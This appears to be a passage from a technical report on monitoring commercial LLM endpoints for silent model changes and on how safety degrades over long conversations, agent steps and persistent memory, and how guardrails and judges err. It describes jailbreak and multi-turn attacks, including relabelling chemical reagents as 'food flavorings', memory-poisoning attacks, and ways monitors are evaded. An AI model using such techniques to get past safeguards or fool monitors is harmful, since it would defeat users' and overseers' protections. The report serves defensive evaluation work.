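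For more than four months in 2025, the researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Rates differed between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The researchers probably missed many small changes because they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. None of the 37 changes was confirmed. Two providers declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

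The method works only where an endpoint returns log probabilities. Only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects applications to many providers, returned them.

### Why tied tokens reveal small changes

The same group later developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a test that needs only the text of the answer (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

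The test depends on the temperature setting T. Suppose only tokens A and B have a realistic chance, and the model's internal score for A exceeds its score for B by a gap g. The model produces A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Dividing by a low temperature T magnifies even a tiny gap between scores. The table shows the effect of a small model change that raises A's score by 0.01, first for a prompt on which A was tied and then for one on which it already led by 2.

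| Temperature | Probability of A, starting from a tie | Probability of A, starting from a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 88.1% → 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At the lowest temperature, answers to the tied prompt go from an even mixture of A and B to almost all A. An observer can see this in a handful of answers. The other prompt gives A every time, before and after the change.

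Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For two tokens, if a small change moves the gap by d, the squared ratio of signal to sampling noise is

p(1 − p) · d² / T²

The number of samples needed to detect the change varies inversely with this ratio. For a tie, p is one half and the ratio is d²/4T², which grows without limit as T approaches zero. If A leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) is roughly e^(−g/T), which shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero and the change becomes undetectable.

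Exact ties between two scores are common, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding inside the computer and to small variations between runs.

### The test for two tied tokens

B3IT first looks for ties by sending many random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. An even tie between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so this search finds three-quarters of such ties. It then samples each chosen prompt n₁ times as a reference and n₂ times at each later check, and reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets.

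For a prompt with two tied tokens, the test can go wrong in two ways:

- **False alarm.** The model hasn't changed, but one set of samples happens to contain only one of the tokens. The probability is at most 2 · (1/2)^n₁ + 2 · (1/2)^n₂.
- **Missed change.** The model now always produces the same one of the two tokens, but the reference samples happened to contain only that token. The probability is at most (1/2)^n₁.

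With 50 reference samples, the chance of missing such a collapse is negligible, and nearly all the risk of a false alarm comes from the later samples. The bound on that risk is 25% with three later samples and 0.2% with ten.

Chauvin and colleagues also prove that no test with n samples in each period can bring the sum of the two error probabilities below (1/2)^(n+1). B3IT's bounds on the two errors add up to 5 · (1/2)^n, which is ten times that limit for any n. Since each additional sample halves both figures, a test that reached the limit would need only three or four fewer samples per period.

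A false-alarm rate of 25% is too high for regular monitoring, so in practice B3IT combines five prompts with three samples each. For each prompt, it calculates the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. If the reference was an even mixture of two tokens, three identical tokens give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. B3IT then averages the distances across the prompts. The probability that all five reach 0.5 by chance is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

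In tests on altered versions of nine open models, this arrangement had an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing would cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

### The live trial

In the trial on commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 candidates for border inputs and found them on 53. They sampled those 53 once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition.

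Together AI's public *Changelog* (2026) confirms one of the eight. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The changelog describes the two as models of the same lineage with compatible behaviour, but Chauvin and colleagues call the new model entirely different. It has about twice as many parameters (14B versus 7B). A deployer who had tested the assistant's refusals on the old model would have had little reason to assume that the new one would refuse the same requests.

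Two other detected changes were in DeepSeek-V3-0324 as served by Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and the researchers suggest the other two companies may have done the same. This is a guess, since the changelog covers only Together AI's service. The remaining five changes have no known explanation.

Eight changes in 53 × 23 endpoint-days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the figures don't show that changes became more frequent. Both rates are too uncertain to forecast changes to a particular endpoint.

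At the average price of the monitored endpoints, hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, and finding and sampling the border inputs cost less than half a cent. In a later, larger search, B3IT found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. That search covered mainly cheap endpoints, so the result may not hold for the most capable models. Two of the endpoints hid the model's reasoning, which kept the program from seeing the first token. Border inputs for one model are also unlikely to work for another, so the company would have to search again after each model change it accepts.

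### What the detectors miss

In the live trial, a change as brief as Grok's in July could begin and end between two daily checks, and even if a check caught it, the four-day rule would exclude it. A deployer that wants to catch such changes has to sample every hour and react to a single high reading, which causes more false alarms.

Some faults affect only a share of requests, as Anthropic's did in 2025. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, a set of 15 samples will probably include at least one, but the average distance may barely change. *API-TAIL* addresses this problem in cases where a provider secretly sends part of its traffic to a cheaper model. It adjusts for shifts that affect a whole batch of answers, such as a different temperature, then counts the individual answers that remain unusual for the advertised model.

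Both of Chauvin's methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they will miss a substitute model that has been in place from the first day. Detecting this requires a trusted copy of the advertised model. Even then, *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's own system prompt can make the advertised model look like a substitute in audits that compare text. It instead compares which tools the model chooses in a set of test situations. For the company assistant, this test would also check a behaviour that the assistant depends on.

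The single-token tests also miss changes that appear only later in an answer. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends them. They consider such cases rare. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and use the original model only for those, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

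### From a detected change to a safety test

Both detectors' statistics measure how far the output has moved, not what the model would say to a harmful request, so an alarm from either one doesn't indicate whether the model has become more or less safe. S could rise by the same amount whether fine-tuning made the model refuse more often or less often.

The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to the effect on safety. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider had superficially altered the program that converts text into tokens. This produced a large statistic but probably didn't affect safety. Conversely, adding one sentence to the system prompt might hardly affect the reply to "x" but make the model more willing to explain how to disable an alarm.

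An alarm should therefore trigger a *regression set*, a fixed collection of test requests that the deployer reruns after every change. The deployer should send these requests through the whole assistant, with its own system prompt and a stored copy of the retrieved passages and tool results. If the unsafe-output rate has risen and nothing else in the context has changed since acceptance, the endpoint is the likely cause. At the rates found in the two studies, alarms from real changes would add one run per endpoint every five to fourteen months, which most deployers can manage.

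The company should also run the regression set on a schedule, even without an alarm, because the detectors miss some changes. SpeechMap's results for Grok 4.20 are a reason to test every mode the assistant uses. The model scored 98.2% with reasoning and only 62.6% without it, mostly because it refused far more often. If the assistant uses both modes, a regression set that covers only one could miss a large change in refusals.

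## How risk builds up within a long session

Employees hold long conversations with the company assistant, give it tasks with many steps, and come back the next day. Some violations arise only from a sequence of actions. Suppose an employee asks why a colleague's account is locked. The assistant finds in the document store that the colleague is on medical leave, then opens a ticket with the help-desk vendor that states this reason. The policy allows the assistant to read the file and open tickets, but not to pass health data to another company. Checking each step separately would miss the violation, because the search is permitted and the ticket looks ordinary without a record of where its information came from.

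Users can also spread a harmful aim over several messages. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), models that resisted a harmful request made in one message complied much more often when a simulated user split it into steps.

As a session gets longer, the conversation history may weaken the model's refusals or lead it to depart from its usual role. Risk can also build up as an agent collects sensitive data and permissions, and as stored memory carries content into later sessions.

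### Refusals in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, acknowledges that the company's safeguards work best in short exchanges. In long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

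In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured the decline in three open models. They started from two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply. The table gives the percentage of safe replies for the medical request, then for the weapons request.

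| Model | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90 / 100 | 46 / 55 | 28 / 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 / 100 | 43 / 61 | 22 / 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85 / 100 | 38 / 52 | 15 / 36 |

Over the session, the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as less harmful while the replies became less safe, so the latest message can't fully explain the decline. But a user can still pursue a harmful aim with a harmless-looking message such as "go on". The number of turns, the repetition and the model's own concessions grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used only two requests and one automatic judge, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

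### Why some models become safer with more context

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the chat transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They then had a range of older and newer models write their own replies to the users' messages. When they added 350 earlier messages to the context, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

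After the researchers controlled for how the chatbot had already behaved in the conversation, each additional 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-related behaviour, such as professing romantic feelings, by about 6. Flattery and active help with harm showed no clear change. The judge's labels matched human labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences are uncertain.

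The same study shows how replaying bad sessions can mislead. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Moore and colleagues expected this drop because they had selected harmful conversations. A deployer that replays its worst sessions after a repair will probably see some improvement even if the repair did nothing, so it should also replay them without the repair.

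More context doesn't make every model less safe. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) role-played a user who gradually comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five models the same test prompts after none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116, and human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, because the longer history also contained more evidence that the user was unwell. The experiment used only one invented history.

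Short tests can miss differences between models that appear only later in a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two versions of ChatGPT, which reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. A deployer therefore needs both short tests and longer ones.

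Newer models have improved. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental distress and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its updated model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% on suicide and self-harm and 16% on harm to others. It did not give the rates before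 and after, so the remaining risk is unclear.

### Drift from the assistant persona

Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models moved from this default. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's normal answers. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

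For each of four subjects, the researchers then had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user is saying than on how long the conversation has run. It can also reverse. After Qwen 3 32B took on the role of an insider-trading broker, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs.

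Position on the axis is a warning sign but does not measure harm. It correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, called *activation capping*. At selected layers of the network, it changes the activation h to

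h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3v and restores the position to 10. At 12, it changes nothing. In two models, capping cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The company can't use it with a rented model because the endpoint doesn't give access to activations. The three models were also well behind the best of their time, and simulated users may behave differently from people.

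### How an agent's risk grows with each step

An agent can become riskier even if the model behaves the same way throughout, because data that it has already read can turn an ordinary action into a leak. An invented example shows how to calculate the risk. At each step, the company assistant moves between states with these probabilities:

| Current state | Nothing sensitive read | Sensitive data read | Policy violated | Ended safely |
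|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sensitive read | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sensitive data read | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

This is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A violation and a safe ending are *absorbing states*, so the session never leaves them once it enters them.

Let a be the probability of an eventual violation when the assistant has read nothing sensitive, and b the probability once it has. After reading sensitive data, it either stays in that state and faces the same risk again, or violates the policy, or ends safely:

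b = 0.6b + 0.1, so b = 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4

From the start, it can reach a violation only by reading sensitive data first:

a = 0.7a + 0.2b, so a = (0.2 / 0.3) · (1/4) = 1/6

The probability of a violation on the very next step is zero at the start, yet one session in six ends in a violation. The risk accumulates as follows:

| Probability of a violation within | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Whole session |
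|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sensitive read | 0% | 2% | 9.4% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Sensitive data read | 10% | 16% | 23.1% | 24.8% | 25% |

An average session lasts five steps, so a dashboard that counts sessions would show violations in 16.7% of them, while one that counts steps would show violations in only 3.3%.

### SafetyDrift

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) estimated a chain of this kind from 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. The agent worked on 40 simulated tasks of four types. After each step, the researchers recorded the most sensitive data it had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules turned these three values into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that had read sensitive data and then taken an irreversible action over the network, such as sending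 an email, counted as having violated the policy.

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% | Under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% | Under 5% |

Pooling the task types made mild states look riskier than critical ones. The risk of a violation within five steps was 46.3% from a mild state and 29.5% from a critical one, because mild states were especially common in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. A deployer should estimate the probabilities separately for each type of task.

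Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from their model, in which a violation is the only absorbing state, meaning the only state an agent can never leave. If the invented example had no safe ending, its eventual risk would also be 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

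A monitor used the estimates to raise an alarm when the predicted risk passed a threshold. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the other 34 runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% of violations and falsely flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Giving it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

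A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling run at the outset, would probably have matched the monitor. If the test runs had the same mix of tasks and violations as the full set, they included 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. Flagging all 40 would also have caught 36 of 38 violations and falsely flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. The test therefore gives no evidence that following the agent's steps predicts violations better than knowing the type of task.

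The rules were also based on which tools the agent used, not on what it sent. An email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed all personal details from it, which may explain part of the 100% rate in communication tasks. This may also have lowered the language-model judges' scores, since the researchers scored them against the same rules.

### Memory across sessions

With persistent memory, risk can continue to build after a session ends. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe how an assistant might process two authorised emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. It stores a summary that gives a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, it promises £20,000, although neither email contained that promise and nobody attacked the system.

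Violations can also rise over time for reasons unrelated to memory. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on an Enron mailbox from the months before the company collapsed, violations accumulated even without memory because the emails became more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, they saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry.

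On two synthetic sets of about 4,000 harmless interactions each, the violation rate generally rose as memory grew. It reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old entries, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for one that kept mainly recent entries. The trend remained when the interactions were shuffled, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. The researchers chose requests likely to cause violations, so these rates are not estimates of how often violations occur in normal use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

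A similar rise occurred in agents that keep their memory in plain files, running on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The agents had a stored note describing a workflow that exposed passwords, and they followed that workflow more often as unrelated notes accumulated. None of them pointed out the problem.

Memory can also alter tool calls. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with harmless personal preferences unrelated to them. A user's habit of skimming novels, for example, could lead the agent to choose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a product catalogue. These preferences worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings in the tool calls, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst cases, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce the largest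 effect. Memory software sometimes made the problem harder to avoid by dropping the personal context and storing the preference as a general instruction.

Attackers can exploit memory too. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites attacks that plant a memory entry through a single tool call or a web page, or hide one that takes effect only in a later session. Detectors that check only prompts and responses largely miss these failures.

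A carefully limited memory can also improve safety. In its May 2026 update, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only in serious cases. In tests of risks spread over several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

### What to measure in each session

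The deployer should report the share of sessions with at least one unsafe output alongside the share of all outputs that are unsafe. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they planned to treat themselves. Unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Overall, 47.5% of replies were unsafe, but 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. Part of the increase after the first reply came from the kind of follow-up question, so the figures don't isolate the effect of conversation history.

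In *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tested chatbots that play characters, only 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues had their first unsafe output at the first turn, and 43.6% had it after the third. To find the risk of a first unsafe output at each turn, the deployer should divide the number of sessions that have one at that turn by the number that reached the turn safely. Of the 2,915 *TAF-MED* conversations that began safely, 1,565 (53.7%) became unsafe at the second turn. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 (16.6%) became unsafe at the third. The overall unsafe rate at the third turn was 53.1%, mostly because of conversations that had already produced an unsafe output.

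The rate of unsafe outputs can rise with turn number even if no session becomes less safe. Suppose 900 sessions end after three turns and 100 last 20 turns, with constant rates of 1% and 5% respectively. The combined rate is 1.4% at the first turn and 5% at the twentieth, because only the riskier sessions last that long. Comparing early and late turns within the same sessions removes this effect. Replaying a late message without the earlier turns can then show whether those turns contributed.

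For sessions with tool calls, the trace should include a running record of the most sensitive data read, the most powerful tool used and any action that can't be undone. This requires sensitivity labels on the company assistant's documents and tickets. An engineer could then see that the ticket about the locked account came after the assistant read a health record.

The record of each memory entry should include the date and whether its content came from the user, a tool, a web page or the model's own summary, as well as the conversation that created it. A merged entry should list all its sources. Otherwise, an engineer who found the £20,000 promise could trace it to the summary but not to the two emails behind it. The deployer can also use this information to compare unsafe-output rates by the origin and age of the entries the model read.

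The deployer can also adapt the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues by running a fixed set of requests each week, both with a read-only copy of the memory and without any memory. A widening gap between the two unsafe-output rates would suggest that the stored entries are the cause, even if employees' questions had changed during the same weeks.

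## How outputs are judged safe or unsafe

All these rates depend on labels from people and programs that make mistakes, and a new context can change how often they do. The company assistant has four sources of labels:

| Source | Information available | When the label arrives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | The message or the answer, sometimes with the rest of the context | Before the employee reads the answer | Computing and delay on every request, harmless answers blocked |
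| Safety judge | As much of the trace as the deployer supplies | Hours or days later | Computing for each sampled answer |
| Human reviewer | The whole trace, including earlier turns | Days later | Staff time, exposure of private text |
| User report | The answer on the screen and the employee's own situation | Whenever someone complains | Cheap to collect, but employees rarely report answers they wanted |

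### What live checks cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for two versions of guardrails that mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The second version increases compute use by only about 1%, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic.

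Much of the saving comes from a *cascade*, in which a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses much more. Suppose the first check adds 0.5% to the compute for an exchange and the second adds 50%. If the first passes on 1% of exchanges, the average added compute is 0.5% + 1% × 50% = 1%. But the second check never receives an exchange that the first one misses, so the first has to flag nearly everything harmful, even if most of its flags are false.

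Anthropic's low-compute check reads the model's activations, which a company that rents its model can't do. OpenAI starts with small text classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, then has a slower model reason about the written policy. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, and OpenAI sometimes runs it in parallel so users don't have to wait. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using runs of its Astra model, at significant cost.

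The open model that OpenAI released with that announcement takes the deployer's policy as input, so the deployer can change the policy without training a new classifier. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

### How much a judge needs to read

An answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful when read with the request. In one kind of attack Anthropic describes, the user gets the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Checking answers together with their requests cut successful jailbreaks by more than half.

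Some faults appear only across several turns of a conversation. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automatic checks with human review of test conversations with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, reviewers who read the full transcripts and tool calls found nine recurring faults, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 faults, none of which the checks had flagged.

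These figures are weak evidence of what a language model can detect, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected faults in 125. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. One test customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming an order, and the judge had no category for allergens.

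Most of the faults concerned quality rather than safety, so the catch rates don't carry over to safety judges, but the design error does. A judge's form needs a category for every rule in the deployer's policy, and the judge's labels have to reach someone who acts on them.

### Why refusals are a poor measure of safety

Many studies treat a refusal as safe and any other reply to a harmful request as unsafe. In the retrieval experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 41% of the 6,920 replies did not count as refusals, but at least two of the three safety judges flagged only about 17% of all replies as unsafe. In many of the replies that were neither refusals nor flagged, the model pointed out the danger and gave safe advice. When asked how to intercept network traffic, for example, Phi-4 explained how to protect a network.

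A reply can also begin like a refusal and then help. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that guardrail models may misjudge such replies. In the experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the model that sorted refusals by reason made the same kind of mistake. Some replies apologised for not having the right documents and then answered from general knowledge. The model counted these as refusals but human readers did not, which explains almost all their disagreements.

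Even a genuine refusal may mean only that the model lacked the information to answer. Phi-4 was asked what method a text called *Harassment Architecture* describes for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it declined because the request was harmful. When given documents about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the subject. The deployer should therefore use separate labels for whether the model refused, why it refused and whether the reply was safe.

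### Guardrails under retrieved context

Retrieved documents can change a guardrail's verdict on the same text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,795 harmful queries and five guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models, which the researchers instructed to act as guardrails.

For the input checks, each guardrail judged every query alone and then with five retrieved paragraphs from English Wikipedia. For the output checks, eight models answered the queries using the paragraphs, producing 54,179 answers. Each guardrail then judged every answer with and without the paragraphs in its context. The *flip rate* is the share of queries or answers on which the two verdicts differ.

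| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of a sample of 150 |

All the queries in the input checks were harmful, so every wrong verdict let a harmful query through. The share that got through rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The output checks could either miss harmful answers or flag safe ones. The researchers labelled 200 changed output verdicts by hand, including 50 on answers to harmless queries. Of the 200, 46.5% changed from safe to unsafe, but only 36.5% were corrections in either direction, so at least 10% were new false alarms.

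A guardrail may be stable on inputs but not on outputs, or the reverse. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on inputs, at 24%, but was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on inputs and the least stable on outputs.

A single document caused much of the effect. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on outputs rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight, and the other guardrails' rates rose by at most 1.5 points as documents were added. But for Llama Guard 4 on inputs, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55.1% with one document to 94.7% with ten. Random documents also caused flips, though for four of the five output guardrails the rate was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower than with relevant documents.

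She and colleagues repeated the input test with 1,569 harmless queries, many of which sounded dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of those went from right to wrong. Wikipedia text seems to push input guardrails towards "safe" verdicts on any query, so they raise fewer false alarms on harmless queries but miss more harmful ones.

Two attempted fixes helped little. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved text lowered the flip rate for all five when they judged outputs, but for only three when they judged inputs. For four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on inputs went from a right verdict to a wrong one. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, while GPT-oss-20B used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

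The company assistant's input guardrail avoids the effect because it checks the message before the search adds context. The output guardrail needs that context to detect that a help-desk ticket repeats health data from a personnel file, but the context may also make its verdicts less stable. The trace should therefore include the exact text that the output guardrail received.

### Using flip rates without labels

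A deployer can calculate a flip rate without knowing which verdicts are right. The deployer runs the guardrail on a sample of recorded answers, once with the retrieved passages and once without, and counts the verdicts that differ. If 160 of 2,000 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 8%. A rise to 14% after a change to the document store would be a warning that the guardrail's errors may have changed too.

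People need to label only the 160 flipped cases to find how the passages changed the error rate. Where the two verdicts agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't change the error rate. If 100 flips went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the passages raised the error rate by (100 − 60) / 2,000, or 2 percentage points.

A low flip rate doesn't prove that a guardrail is accurate, since one that calls everything safe never flips. Also, some flips are correct. She et al. assume that harmless documents should never change a verdict, which makes sense for general rules about weapons or hate speech. But under a rule against disclosing personnel data, the guardrail may need the source document to recognise a violation.

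### How far judges agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two judges with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and C is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its usual number of flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the retrieval experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, but 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

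Raw agreement can hide differences between judges when most answers are safe. If two judges each flag 17% of answers, they would agree on 72% by chance (0.17² + 0.83²). A kappa of 0.47 then means that they agree on 85% of answers, but each judge flags only 56% of the answers the other flags.

The three judges also responded differently to different kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of replies each judge flagged, averaged over all models and conditions.

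| Subject of the request | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Explosives | 25.0 | 33.8 | 24.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, which probably explains why it flagged almost no replies about fraud. If requests shifted from explosives to fraud, its flag rate could fall from 34% to almost zero, while the other two judges would still flag about 15%. This gap doesn't show in the judges' overall flag rates, which differ by less than six points.

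General language models also judge some subjects less well than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit harm such as violence.

A deployer should expect some labels to change even if it only rewords the judge's prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one small model labeled about 2.46 million outputs under three versions of its judging prompt. All three versions produced the same label for 75.1% of the outputs. They agreed on 80.2% of replies that complied with the request but on 62.3% of refusals, probably because the judge saw the output without the request. These figures measure the judge's consistency, not its accuracy.

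People also disagree about whether outputs are safe. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models and three people scored 80 examples, and the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. Agreement between models and people (kappa) was 0.71 for the reasoning a model wrote before answering and 0.74 for its final answers. The sample was small and balanced by design, so it doesn't show how the judges would handle live traffic, where unsafe answers are rare.

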